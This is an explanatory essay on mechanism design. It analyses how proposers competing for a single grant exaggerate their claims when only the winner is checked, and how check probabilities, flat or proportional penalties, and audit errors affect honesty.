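# Exaggeration by competing proposers when only the winning claim is checked

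## Choosing a proposal by its claim and checking only the winner

People who choose among proposals often know only what the proposers say about them. Economists study this problem in mechanism design, the theory of how to write rules for people who have private information and their own aims. *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) describes a venture capital firm choosing among start-ups, a government deciding which town will get a hospital, and a dean with one post that several departments want. The applicants know more than the person choosing, and each wants the prize even if another applicant would make better use of it. Asking applicants to bid money is rarely practical, since a funding agency, for example, can hardly ask researchers to pay for their grants. The chooser can investigate, but investigation is expensive, so she may check only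 the claim that is about to win or has already won.

Even a late check can expose extensive cheating. *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties* (Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk, 2017) cites a vendor of food baskets for Syria who made about $106,000 by manipulating the contents of more than 55,000 baskets. The organisation running the aid programme found the discrepancies, and the vendor lost its eligibility for further work.

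### A foundation with one grant

Suppose a foundation has one grant to give and n people apply. Each project's true value is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 100, independent of the other projects' values. Each applicant knows their own project's value, but the foundation knows only the range, so it asks each applicant to state a value. It has the budget to check one of these statements.

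The foundation is the *principal*, the person or body that chooses a proposal and can order a check. The applicants are the *proposers*, and the value a proposer states is the *claim*. *Exaggeration* is the claim minus the value the proposer believes is true. For example, someone who believes a project is worth 60 and claims 85 exaggerates by 25 points. The winner gains a *prize*, V, which covers the money and whatever else comes with winning. V need not depend on the project's value to the foundation, so a proposer with a worthless project may want the grant as much as anyone.

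A *check* is an investigation that reveals the true value behind a claim, perfectly or with some error. If it exposes a false claim, the proposer receives a penalty. A *flat penalty* is the same for every exposed false claim, while a *proportional penalty* grows with the exaggeration. The *default* is what the principal does, without any check, when no claim is high enough. For instance, the foundation might renew last year's grant unless somebody claims more than 70.

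If every claim were accurate, the highest would belong to the best project. With n proposers, that project's value would average 100n/(n + 1) points, or 67 with two proposers, 75 with three and 91 with ten. The check would never find anything wrong. But proposers can lie or be mistaken about their own projects.

### Honest error and the optimizer's curse

Even if proposers don't lie, they have only estimates of what their projects are worth. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the option with the highest estimate tends to be worth less than its estimate, even when every estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors average out to zero. This happens because the highest estimate is usually one with an error in its favor. In their simplest case, an analyst independently estimates three options whose true value is exactly zero, with normally distributed errors that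 have a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average.

More options make a large overestimate more likely. If F(v) is the probability that one estimate falls below v, the probability that all n estimates do is F(v)^n, which shrinks as n grows. The highest estimate therefore tends to rise as options are added, even though the true values don't change. Smith and Winkler give these figures for equally good options, in standard deviations of the estimates:

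| Number of options | Average disappointment |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 1.03 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 7 | 1.35 |
| 10 | 1.54 |

The disappointment grows slowly after the first few options. For thirty options it is around two standard deviations, according to a textbook passage by Russell and Norvig quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (Muehlhauser, 2011). In the grant example, if ten projects are all worth 50 and each proposer's honest estimate has a standard deviation of 10 points, the winning claim will average about 65, but the foundation will get a project worth 50.

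The result does not depend on the normal distribution. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. Let the chosen option have estimate E and true value T, and let the truly best option have estimate E′ and true value T′. Then E is at least E′, because the principal picked the highest estimate, and T is at most T′, because no option has a higher true value than the best one. So E − T is at least E′ − T′. Which option is truly best does not depend on the estimates, so its error E′ − T′ averages zero. The average of E − T is therefore at least zero.

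The size of the disappointment depends on how close the options' true values are. It is greatest when they are equal, since even perfect estimates could not separate the options. When Smith and Winkler spread three true values apart, at −Δ, 0 and +Δ, the disappointment fell, but an error in their simulation made the decline look much too fast. *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives an average disappointment of 0.54 rather than 0.22 when the values are one standard deviation apart, and 0.21 rather than 0.05 when they are two apart. Anyone who works from the 2006 figure will expect too little disappointment when the candidates differ somewhat but not by much, as they do on a good shortlist.

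Errors that the proposals share matter less for the curse. Smith and Winkler imagine two equally good options, each with an estimate that is as likely to be too high as too low, by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one estimate is too high, and the principal will pick that one. If the errors are always the same, the chance drops to 50% and the principal is not disappointed on average. Ten grant applications that all rely on the same forecast of future demand may all be wrong, but choosing the highest does not make that shared error worse.

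Choosing the proposal with the highest estimate is still sensible if the estimates are about equally reliable. Gelman (2026), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, attributes the error to the forecast of what the choice will bring, not to the choice itself. He also accepts a commenter's comparison with the winner's curse in bidding, where the lowest bidder for a contract has probably underestimated the cost and stands to lose money on the job. The principal should therefore expect a lower value than the winning estimate, and there are ways to work out how much lower.

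She should also be careful about what she accepts as confirmation. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, found that judging a decision with the model that chose it leaves the same bias in place. All but two of the 55 *Management Science* papers they surveyed estimated the gain from a new decision rule using a model's predictions of what would have happened under it, whether or not the same model had chosen the rule. They also simulated a refugee-placement problem in which no placement rule could do better than random assignment, and the usual method still reported employment gains of around 60%. Splitting the data so that one model chooses and another evaluates does not remove the bias if the models are biased. For the foundation, this suggests that rereading the winner's own projections, or rerunning the spreadsheet behind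 them, does very little to check the claim.

### Deliberate exaggeration

A winning claim can exceed the truth because a proposer lied, but this can also happen when every proposer is honest. Garrabrant separates the two cases in *Goodhart Taxonomy*, which discusses Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking a goal once people use it for control. In his basketball example, height helps, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best player, so a coach who selects on height alone will be disappointed even if nobody lies. Aspiring players may also lie about their height. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) identify the honest case with the optimizer's curse. They add that manipulation is harder to observe while selection pressure is weak, partly because those who plan to manipulate a measure would rather wait until the testing is over. A pilot round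 with small stakes may therefore show no sign of manipulation even if proposers plan to exaggerate later.

For someone designing a selection, the important difference between exaggeration and honest error is that exaggeration responds to the rules. Doubling the penalty for false claims directly changes what a liar can expect to gain. It may make an honest proposer more cautious, but it will not make the forecast much more accurate. A shortfall alone does not show whether the proposer lied or made an honest error. With ten equal projects and errors of 10 points, the winning claim would exceed the truth by 15 points on average even if every proposer were perfectly honest. A foundation that treats every such gap as a lie will punish people for its own method of choosing.

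Some grant applicants admit to exaggerating. The Conversation's *Academics admit feeling pressure to embellish possible impact of research* reports that several senior academics interviewed in the UK and Australia likened writing statements of future impact to creating "falsehoods" and "untruths". It is harder to establish whether inflated language helps win funding. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Use of Promotional Language in Grant Applications and Grant Success*, counted 139 promotional words, such as "revolutionary", in more than 11,000 funded and rejected applications. At the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large private funder of medical research, the estimated chance of funding rose from 14% for the applications with the least promotional wording to 22% for those with the most, after adjustment for the applicants' records. Qiu and colleagues warn against reading this as a reward for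 hype, because other work links promotional wording to real novelty and later citations. Their data do not include a check of the proposed projects' true value, so they cannot show whether exaggeration improved the chance of funding.

### What each proposer does given what the others do

Whether a lie pays depends on what the other proposers claim, and their lies depend on the same calculation. An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which no one gains by changing only his or her own. Take two proposers, Ada with a project worth 60 and Bo with one worth 40, and suppose for simplicity that each knows the other's value. The grant is worth $100,000 to either of them. The foundation gives it to the higher claim and tosses a coin if there is a tie. Each proposer can tell the truth or claim 100. A winner who lied has a one-in-two chance of exposure, and exposure costs the whole grant. The expected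 gains, in thousands of dollars, are these:

| | Bo claims 40 | Bo claims 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ada claims 60 | Ada 100, Bo 0 | Ada 0, Bo 50 |
| Ada claims 100 | Ada 50, Bo 0 | Ada 25, Bo 25 |

Honesty on both sides is not an equilibrium, because Bo can earn 50 instead of nothing by lying. Bo does better by lying whatever Ada does. Ada would rather be honest if Bo were, but she can see that Bo will claim 100, in which case honesty earns her nothing and lying earns her 25. So both claim 100, and neither can gain by changing only their own claim. The foundation then tosses a coin between a project worth 60 and one worth 40, so it gets 50 on average instead of the 60 it would have got from honest claims.

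Ada lies although she has the better project, and she ends up far worse off than if both had told the truth. A higher risk of exposure would reduce Bo's gain from lying but not remove it, because honesty earns him nothing. Lying would become pointless only if the risk wiped out the whole expected prize. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk find the same outcome with any number of proposers who do not know one another's values. If the highest claim wins and the penalty takes only part of the prize, everyone claims the maximum and the foundation does no better than choosing at random.

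### What the principal can change

Besides using the rule "highest claim wins", the principal can decide how often to check the winning claim. The *check probability* is the chance that she catches a false winning claim by checking it, so it depends on both how often and how well she checks. If a foundation audits half of its winners and its audits detect four in five false claims, its check probability is 0.4.

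She can also set the penalty, within limits. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk point out that a winner enjoys part of the prize before anyone can take it away, and that a court may side with the winner. If the foundation can recover only three quarters of the grant from a winner it catches lying, a winner who lies loses 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3 of the prize on average. This fraction is the *expected loss share*, c. In the example of Ada and Bo, c was one half.

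The number of competitors is a third choice. Adding proposers makes it more likely that one of them has an excellent project, but it also increases the temptation to lie, because an honest proposer is less likely to win. If everyone tells the truth, a proposer with a project worth 80 beats a single rival 80% of the time, but beats nine rivals only about 13% of the time.

The models also differ in when the principal checks. In Ben-Porath and colleagues' model, she checks the highest claim before handing over the prize, so a liar gets nothing. In Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk's, she learns the truth afterwards, when she can only take something back. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk do not regard the timing itself as essential, because their model would become equivalent to that of Ben-Porath and colleagues if the principal could recover the entire prize with certainty and checks cost money. Both models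 assume *commitment*, meaning the principal can bind herself in advance to a rule for choosing, checking and punishing. Without it, proposers have to guess whether she will really pay for the check.

Finally, the principal has to decide what happens if the winner fails the check. She might give the grant to another proposer, fall back on the default, start again, or fine the winner but leave the grant in place. Her choice affects how proposers behave before any check. If the grant passes to the runner-up and she has already used her only check, a proposer can win without being checked by coming second to a liar.

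## Setting the check and the penalty when every detected lie costs the same

Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk found that a "highest claim wins" rule leads every proposer to claim the maximum if the penalty is flat and the expected loss share c is below one.

### How honesty unravels

In another version of the Ada and Bo example, c is still 0.5, but neither knows what the other's project is worth, only that any value from 0 to 100 is equally likely.

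Suppose first that Ada expects Bo to be honest. If her project is worth 30 and she says so, she wins 30% of the time. If she claims 100, she is certain to win because Bo's honest claim will be lower, and she keeps half the prize on average. So she should lie, and the same is true for any project worth less than 50. She should claim 100 rather than tell a smaller lie, because a claim of 31 carries the same penalty and is less likely to win.

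Bo can do the same calculation, so Ada should expect him to claim 100 whenever his project is worth less than 50. This makes honesty less attractive to her. If her project is worth 80, she now wins honestly only when Bo's is worth between 50 and 80, which happens 30% of the time. If she claims 100 instead, she beats Bo whenever he is honest and wins half the coin tosses when he also claims 100. She therefore wins 75% of the time and keeps 37.5% of the prize on average. Honesty is now better only if her project is worth more than 87.5.

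Bo can work this out too. If he lies whenever his project is worth less than 87.5, even a rival who honestly claims 99 wins only 11.5% of the time, while claiming 100 earns the rival 28% of the prize on average. Honesty is then no longer the better choice at any value.

| Ada expects Bo to lie if his project is worth less than | What she expects from claiming 100, as a share of the prize | Honesty is better for her only above |
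|---|---|---|
| 0 (he never lies) | 50% | 50 |
| 50 | 37.5% | 87.5 |
| 87.5 | 28% | no value |

Both end up claiming 100. Each then expects a quarter of the prize, half of what they would average if both were honest. The foundation gets a project worth 50 on average instead of 67.

A larger loss share slows this down but doesn't stop it. If c is 0.9, only people with projects worth less than 10 gain by lying when their rival is honest, and it takes fourteen rounds of this reasoning, instead of three, before nobody is honest. A proposer with almost no chance of winning honestly still prefers a tenth of a prize to nothing. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk give the general condition that proposers will be honest only if the worst of them has at least 1 − c times the best one's chance of winning. "Highest claim wins" gives the worst proposer no chance, so it breaks this condition for every c below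 one, although other selection rules can satisfy it.

More competitors make the first step much larger. With ten proposers, an honest claim has to beat nine others, so a project worth x wins with probability (x/100)^9, which reaches one half only when x is about 93. Everyone below 93 therefore gains by claiming 100 even if all nine rivals are honest, and after one more round of reasoning, so does everyone else. Raising c to 0.9 lowers the first cutoff only to 77, compared with 10 when there are two proposers. The foundation can also lose more, because the best of ten projects is worth 91 on average, while a random one is still worth 50.

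These rounds are steps in an argument, and proposers who understand the rule could go straight to the end, though those who learn from experience might take longer. In a competition that runs every year, proposers with the weakest projects would probably inflate their claims first. A foundation that saw mostly honest claims in its first year could not assume that claims would stay honest.

### How likely a check has to be

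The trouble comes from the part of the prize that a liar keeps. The principal can remove it by checking before she hands over the prize, refusing to give it to a liar, and charging a fine as well. Let q be the check probability and L the fine. A liar with the highest claim gets the prize V with probability 1 − q and pays L with probability q, so the lie is worth

(1 − q)V − qL

on average. This is zero or less when

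q ≥ V/(V + L).

The required check probability depends only on the ratio of the fine to the prize. The last column of this table gives the required probability when the principal checks after the award and can recover only three quarters of the prize, which changes the condition to q ≥ V/(0.75V + L).

| Fine on top of losing the prize | Check probability needed before the award | Check probability needed after the award |
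|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | Impossible |
| Half the prize | 67% | 80% |
| Equal to the prize | 50% | 57% |
| Three times the prize | 25% | 27% |
| Nine times the prize | 10% | 10.3% |

A foundation that can only withhold the grant, with no fine, must check every winning claim before the award to deter lying. A liar caught at that stage is no worse off than an honest loser, so any chance of escaping the check makes lying worthwhile. Checking every winner after the award is not enough, because a liar who is caught still keeps a quarter of the prize. The difference between the two columns almost disappears as the fine grows, so a foundation that can impose a large fine loses little deterrence by checking late.

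The formula does not depend on the number of competitors. A proposer's expected gain from lying is the chance that the lie wins multiplied by the value of winning with a lie, and competitors affect only the chance of winning. If the value of winning with a lie is zero or negative, honesty is the best choice whatever the others claim. If it is even slightly positive, a proposer with a worthless project will lie however many rivals there are. This assumes that nobody can collect the prize without facing the same check, for example as runner-up to a liar. The expected loss share c equals q(V + L)/V, so it reaches one, and the unravelling stops, when the check probability q is V/(V + L).

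A similar formula appears when there is no competition. *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat, 2026) considers students who mark their own home exams and a teacher who can make some of them repeat the exam under supervision. If a student claims a grade t and the largest possible penalty is a grade of −ξ, the teacher has to check the claim with probability t/(t + ξ), which is V/(V + L) with the grade as the prize. When the check is exact, no scheme that keeps students honest and grades them accurately can check less often. If the worst outcome for a cheat is a grade of zero, and some students deserve zero, the teacher has to check everyone.

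Meir and colleagues also show that if the teacher gives every student at least a grade γ without a check, the required check probability falls to (t − γ)/(t + ξ), because a weak student has less to gain by cheating. The foundation could similarly pay every loser a consolation sum. With a $100,000 grant, no fine and $20,000 for each loser, the required check probability falls from 100% to 80%. But with ten applicants the foundation would spend $180,000 on these payments to avoid a fifth of its checks, so this makes sense only when there are few applicants or checks are extremely expensive.

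Many principals cannot fine anyone. *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (2025) studies one who allocates something repeatedly and can audit only after each award, when the winner has already enjoyed it. Without money, she can punish people only through how she treats them in later rounds. She can, for example, ban a liar from future competitions, and the severity of the ban depends on how much the liar would have won. With ten equally good applicants, each can expect a tenth of a grant per round, so a ten-round ban takes away about one grant and requires a check probability of 50%. With two applicants, the same ban takes away five grants, and 17% is enough. These figures ignore that people care less about distant rounds, but they show how the number of competitors can matter again through its effect on the penalty. A ban is probably weakest against people whose projects are always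 poor, since they had little chance of winning in future.

### The sudden change at the threshold

Suppose the grant is worth $100,000 and the fine is another $100,000, so the threshold is 50%. A proposer who wins with a lie gains $2,000 on average if the check probability is 49% and loses $2,000 on average if it is 51%. The difference is small for any one proposer, but in the model everyone claims 100 at 49% and tells the truth at 51%.

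Behaviour changes abruptly at the threshold because a flat penalty punishes small lies as much as large ones. A proposer who lies at all may as well claim the maximum, and once some do, the others have to follow or lose. Raising the check probability from 10% to 40%, which is still below the threshold, would therefore catch more liars but make nobody honest. Most of the benefit of checking comes from crossing the threshold.

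Aiming exactly at the threshold is risky because the principal has to guess V. A grant may bring prestige, later funding or a job, and she does not see what these are worth to the winner. If the foundation sets the check probability at 52% because it thinks the prize is worth $100,000, but applicants value it at $120,000, the true threshold is 54.5% and everyone lies. Applicants also respond to the check probability they expect, which may be lower than the one the foundation has planned, especially if they doubt that it will check.

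### Which assumptions matter

The prediction that everyone claims 100 requires the scale to have a maximum. Without one, there would be no largest lie to settle on, because each liar would want to claim slightly more than the others. The threshold does not require a maximum, because it concerns whether winning with any lie is worthwhile. Most real scales have a maximum, such as a score out of ten or a probability of success, and claims may bunch there even when lying is costly. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) models a single informed person who wants to seem better than he is and pays a cost for misrepresenting the truth. Some of the people at the upper end still send the same highest messages, however much weight they give to that cost.

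The model also assumes that only the risk of being caught deters people from lying, which is wrong for many people. Laske, in *Essays in Behavioral and Experimental Economics*, reports an online experiment in which one participant, the sender, saw the result of a ten-sided die and reported a number to another participant. The sender earned $15 if the other person then picked a wrong number and $5 if they picked the right one, on top of a $10 participation fee, so senders had a financial reason to lie. One in twenty participants received these payments. Without audits, 51.7% of the senders lied, so nearly half told the truth even though lying was profitable and carried no risk of a penalty.

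Laske then added audits, with a fine of either half or all of the sender's earnings, and varied the chance of an audit between groups of about 150 people:

| Chance of an audit | Lied, fine of half the earnings | Lied, fine of all earnings |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 31.5% | 24.7% |
| 10% | 33.1% | 19.5% |
| 25% | 34.0% | 22.8% |
| 50% | 34.2% | 23.0% |

The larger fine reduced lying, but the chance of an audit made no clear difference. Under the larger fine, a sender who expects to be believed earns more on average by lying only if the chance of an audit is below 40%. Yet lying did not drop sharply at that threshold. About a quarter of the senders lied when the chance was 5%, and almost as many lied when it was 50%. This result counts against combining check probability and penalty into one number, as the expected loss share does. A 25% chance of losing everything and a 50% chance of losing half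 leave a liar with the same average earnings, but 22.8% of the senders lied in the first case and 34.2% in the second.

People did respond to the chance of an audit once they had something to compare it with. When Laske asked the same senders what they would do at each of the four probabilities, lying fell as the probability rose, from 44.2% to 27.4% under the smaller fine and from 19.8% to 3.1% under the larger one. In another version, senders played many rounds and learned after each whether an audit had caught them. The probability had no effect in the first round but began to matter as they gained experience. A foundation whose applicants apply only once should therefore not expect much from quietly doubling its audits. It would probably do better to publish the old and new audit rates side by side or make the penalty more prominent.

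Participants in the experiment did not compete, though, and competition makes a dishonest minority matter more. If each of ten applicants had a 22.5% chance of claiming 100, which is the average rate of lying under the larger fine, at least one would do so 92% of the time and beat all the honest applicants. The reluctance to lie that Laske found may therefore make the average claim much more accurate than the model predicts but do little for the accuracy of the winning claim.

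The threshold also applies only to proposers who care solely about average gains. Someone who dislikes risk will turn down a 90% chance of winning $100,000 with a 10% chance of losing $900,000, although the gamble breaks even on average. *law, public enforcement of* (2008), an entry in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics, considers an authority that raises a fine and lowers the chance of detection so that deterrence stays the same. When people are risk-averse, the average fine they pay falls, because the risk itself also deters them. A checking rate of V/(V + L) is therefore higher than necessary for such proposers. The entry adds that the extra risk harms the people who bear it, and that this harm can outweigh the savings on enforcement.

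A more practical problem with very large fines is that some applicants can't pay them. An organisation with $200,000 in the bank cannot pay $900,000, and if it goes bankrupt, the unpaid part of the fine matters little to it. For a $100,000 grant, the effective fine is then $200,000 and the required check probability is 33%, more than three times what it would be if the organisation could pay in full. The foundation therefore has to base its level of checking on the applicants with the least to lose.

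### When the check makes mistakes

So far, an honest winner has never been penalized. Real audits sometimes miss a lie and sometimes flag an honest claim as a lie. Missed lies are fairly easy to deal with, because the check probability already allows for them and the principal can audit more often, but false accusations are harder to offset.

Suppose an audit catches four liars in five but also wrongly condemns one honest winner in ten. If the grant and the fine are $100,000 each, the foundation needs a 50% chance of catching a lying winner, so it has to audit 62.5% of winners. An honest winner then has a 6.25% chance of losing $200,000 (the grant plus the fine), an average loss of $12,500. Raising the fine to $900,000 cuts the required audit rate to 12.5%, but an honest winner's average loss is still $12,500, because the 1.25% chance of being condemned now means losing $1 million.

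The two figures agree because, at the threshold, an honest winner's average loss is the prize multiplied by the false-alarm rate and divided by the detection rate, whatever the size of the fine. A larger fine saves money on audits, but honest winners are then fined less often and more heavily, so their average loss stays the same. Only a more accurate audit reduces it. If the audit condemned honest winners half as often as liars, honest winners would lose half the prize on average.

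Meir and colleagues require that a truthful student never get less than he or she deserves, which rules out a flat penalty if checks can produce false accusations. When checks are noisy, they require this only on average and vary the grade with the measured result, so that a small shortfall is penalized less than a large one. Even then they need negative grades, and they conjecture that without them nothing works better than a mixture of checking everyone and giving everyone full marks.

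*Buying Data of Unknown Quality* (Hu, Wainwright and Bates, 2026) keeps a flat penalty and makes the test more forgiving. In its auction, a buyer wants to estimate some quantity and buys all the data from one seller. Sellers differ in their cost per data point and in how noisy their data are, and each reports a price and a noise level. The buyer multiplies the two to get a price per unit of information, chooses the lowest, and pays the winner at the runner-up's price. She then estimates the noise in the winner's data, without testing the losers', and if it is higher than the winner reported, she cancels the contract and pays nothing. The seller has already paid to produce the data, and this loss acts as a fine.

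A seller who understates the noise gains in two ways. The claim is more likely to win, and the buyer, thinking each data point is more informative, orders fewer of them for the same total payment. But if the buyer could measure the noise exactly, no seller could gain from a false report, whatever the others reported. This matches the first row of the earlier table, where a check that always happens and never errs needs no separate fine.

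A finite sample gives only an estimate of the noise, so the obvious test, which rejects the data whenever the measured noise is above the claimed level, fails a seller whose claim is exactly right about half the time. Hu and colleagues show that an honest seller expects to gain from winning only if the probability of passing is at least the seller's own cost per unit of information divided by the runner-up's price. With a cost of 8 and a runner-up's price of 10, the seller needs to pass at least 80% of the time. Passing only half the time would bring an average payment of 5 against a cost of 8, so the seller would rather stay out despite having the best offer.

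Their remedy is to reject the data only if they are clearly noisier than promised, for instance with a safety margin that lets an honest seller pass about 95% of the time. The same seller then receives 9.5 on average and makes a profit. Hu and colleagues prove that, as the buyer purchases more data, it becomes nearly optimal for a seller, whatever the others do, to claim slightly worse quality than the true level and ask a slightly higher price to cover the remaining risk of failure. Both adjustments shrink towards zero, and under standard assumptions about the test, the bound on them shrinks roughly like the square root of (log N)/N, where N is the guaranteed number of data points. Going from 100 data points to 10,000 makes the bound about seven times smaller.

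They also simulated an auction with ten sellers of human labels for images. The buyer wanted to know how often an image classifier agreed with people, and sellers could exaggerate how many independent labels they had for each image, for example by reusing some. Without a test, a seller facing honest rivals did best by exaggerating as much as possible. With the lenient test, the best strategy was to understate quality very slightly. The strict test produced less accurate claims than the lenient one, because honest sellers understated much more to protect themselves against bad luck. It also left fewer sellers willing to take part.

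A data buyer can make the test more accurate by ordering more data, but the foundation has only one project to check. The applicants' own forecasts may also be wrong even when they are honest. In the earlier example, ten projects are all worth 50 and honest estimates have a standard deviation of 10 points. A single honest forecast is too high half the time. The winning forecast is the highest of ten and is too high 99.9% of the time, so penalizing any shortfall would penalize nearly every honest winner. Allowing a shortfall of 16 points, enough to pass 95% of individual honest forecasts, would still fail 40% of honest winners. To pass 95% of them, the foundation would have to allow about 26 points.

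Such a wide margin gives applicants room to exaggerate. Suppose they know exactly what their projects are worth, as in the original model, and the check is otherwise strong enough to deter lying. Everyone can then add 26 points without risk. Projects worth less than 74 keep their order, because their claims all rise by the same amount. But anyone with a project worth more than 74 can safely claim 100, and the foundation has to choose among those applicants at random. With ten applicants, the winning project would be worth about 86 on average, which is 5 points less than with perfectly honest claims and 36 points more than when everyone claims the maximum.

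## Setting penalties that grow with the exaggeration

Under a flat penalty, proposers who exaggerate have no reason to stop short of the maximum. A proportional penalty rises with every extra point of exaggeration, so proposers have to weigh a larger penalty against a better chance of winning, and they usually exaggerate only moderately.

Suppose the foundation charges the winner $5,000 for every point by which the claim exceeds the project's true value, and its check probability is 0.4. The winner then loses $2,000 on average for each point of exaggeration. Call this expected rate s. It is the check probability multiplied by the penalty per point. Losers pay nothing, whatever they claimed. A proposer with a project worth t who claims m therefore expects to gain

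(chance of winning with m) × [V − s(m − t)].

With a grant of $100,000, winning stops being worthwhile once the exaggeration reaches 50 points, because the expected penalty then equals the prize. This number, V/s, is the break-even exaggeration. A more valuable prize raises it, and more checking or a larger penalty per point lowers it.

### A claim works like a bid

Dividing the expected gain by s changes only the units, and leaves

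(chance of winning with m) × [(V/s + t) − m].

This is what a bidder expects in a first-price auction, where everyone submits a sealed bid and the highest bidder wins and pays their bid. A proposer whose project is worth 60 is in the same position as a bidder who values an object at 110. Claiming 110 would win often but leave no profit, so the proposer claims less.

How much less depends on the competition. Suppose better projects come with higher claims, and write m(x) for the claim that goes with a project worth x. A proposer who makes that claim beats all n − 1 rivals with probability (x/100)^(n − 1). In equilibrium, someone with a project worth t must do best by making the claim that goes with t, so a slightly higher or lower claim can't bring any gain. Setting the derivative of the expected gain to zero at x = t gives

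(n − 1)[V/s + t − m(t)] = t m′(t).

The left side comes from the better chance of winning with a higher claim, and the right side from the larger penalty. The only solution that stays finite for a worthless project is

m(t) = V/s + t(n − 1)/n.

For very good projects, this formula can give a claim below the true value. The foundation doesn't reward understatement, so these proposers tell the truth. The equilibrium claim is therefore the larger of t and V/s + t(n − 1)/n.

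Take Ada, whose project is worth 60, and Bo, her only rival, whose project's value she doesn't know. The break-even exaggeration is 50, so Bo claims 50 plus half his project's value. Ada's options include these:

| Ada's claim | Chance of winning | Average gain if she wins | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (the truth) | 20% | $100,000 | $20,000 |
| 70 | 40% | $80,000 | $32,000 |
| 80 | 60% | $60,000 | $36,000 |
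| 90 | 80% | $40,000 | $32,000 |
| 100 | 100% | $20,000 | $20,000 |

She does best by claiming 80, as the formula predicts.

The nearest published equivalent is a study of road building, *Procurement Contracting with Time Incentives* (Bajari and Lewis, 2009). It shows that when contractors promise both a price and a completion time, their competition reduces to an ordinary first-price auction. An earlier paper, *A Model of Electoral Competition with Incomplete Information* (Banks, 1990), models two election candidates who announce the policies they would carry out. Only the winner is penalized for a false announcement, and the penalty grows with the announcement's distance from the truth.

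### Who exaggerates, and by how much

The exaggeration is V/s − t/n, or zero if that is negative. Someone with a worthless project exaggerates by V/s, which is 50 points here. Someone whose project is worth 100 doesn't exaggerate when there are two proposers, but exaggerates by 40 points when there are ten.

The term t/n is the best project's average lead over its strongest rival. If a project worth 60 beats one rival, that rival's project is worth 30 on average, so the average lead is 30. With nine rivals, it is only 6. Even when values are not evenly spread, the exaggeration equals the break-even amount minus the expected lead, as long as this difference is positive. Proposers with nearly identical projects will therefore exaggerate by almost the break-even amount, and expected penalties will use up most of the prize.

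The best project still wins, as it would if everyone were honest, because a better project always comes with a higher claim. If Ada's project is worth 60 and Bo's is worth 40, they claim 80 and 70, so Ada wins. This result depends on the break-even exaggeration being the same for everyone, since a proposer with less to lose could claim more than a rival with a better project.

The winning claim can still be far too high. When V/s is at least 100/n, the winner exaggerates by V/s − 100/(n + 1) points on average. When V/s is lower, some proposers are honest, and their exaggeration must be counted as zero in the average.

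| Break-even exaggeration, V/s | 2 proposers | 5 proposers | 10 proposers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 67 | 83 | 91 |
| 50 | 17 | 33 | 41 |
| 25 | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

With two proposers, doubling the expected penalty from $2,000 to $4,000 per point of exaggeration reduces the winner's average exaggeration from 17 points to 2. The winner's average penalty also falls, from about $33,000 to about $8,000, so the winner is better off under the harsher rule. Proposers exaggerate partly to keep up with one another, and a higher rate restrains all of them. With ten proposers, the same change reduces the average penalty from $82,000 to $64,000.

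These figures assume that claims can go above 100. With ten proposers and a break-even exaggeration of 50, someone whose project is worth 100 would claim 140. If the foundation's form stops at 100, nearly everyone with a project worth more than 50 will claim 100, because they would be exaggerating by less than the break-even amount. The foundation then has to choose among them at random and gets a project worth about 75 instead of 91. To keep the ranking intact on a scale that ends at 100, the expected rate has to be at least nV/100, which is $2,000 a point with two proposers and $10,000 with ten. Unlike the flat-penalty threshold, this minimum rises with the number of proposers.

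A limit on the penalty causes more trouble than a limit on the scale. The largest equilibrium exaggeration in the example is 50 points, for which a winner who is caught owes $250,000. If the foundation can only take back the $100,000 grant, exaggerating by more than 20 points adds nothing to the penalty, and claims unravel as they do under a flat penalty. The foundation must be able to collect V divided by the check probability, even though very few winners will owe that much, since a worthless project hardly ever wins.

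At a check probability of 0.4, a flat penalty of $250,000 would make everyone honest. It is the better choice if the foundation can impose it, knows what the prize is worth and never makes a mistake in checking. The proportional penalty does less harm when these conditions fail. If the audit wrongly finds an honest winner 3 points short, the winner pays $15,000 instead of $250,000. If the foundation has underestimated the prize and the grant is really worth $120,000 to applicants, the flat penalty no longer makes everyone honest. Under the proportional penalty with two proposers, the winner's average exaggeration rises only from 17 points to 27, and the best project still wins if the scale goes high enough to fit the claims.

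### Making losers pay as well

Penalizing only the winner is least effective against proposers with poor projects, who are the most tempted to lie, because they seldom win and so seldom face a penalty. Li and Qiu (2026), in *Allocating Resources under Strategic Misrepresentation*, study a rule under which everyone pays a fixed amount per point of exaggeration, win or lose. In their model this payment is the cost of fabricating evidence, as when a firm sets up shell companies to overstate its capacity. The same formula applies if the foundation checks losers as often as winners and fines them at the same rate.

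When the highest claim wins and every proposer pays a penalty for exaggerating, a proposer gains from adding a point only if it raises the expected prize by more than the expected penalty. If two proposers are both honest, adding a point would raise either one's chance of winning by one percentage point, which is worth $1,000. An expected penalty of $2,000 a point therefore leaves neither with a reason to lie. If only the winner paid this penalty, the average winner would exaggerate by 17 points.

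With ten proposers, an extra point is worth only $35 to someone whose project is worth 50, because that person will almost certainly lose anyway. It is worth $2,000 to someone whose project is worth about 83, and more above that. So only proposers above that value exaggerate, which reverses the pattern under the winner-pays rule. The winner exaggerates by about 9 points on average instead of 41.

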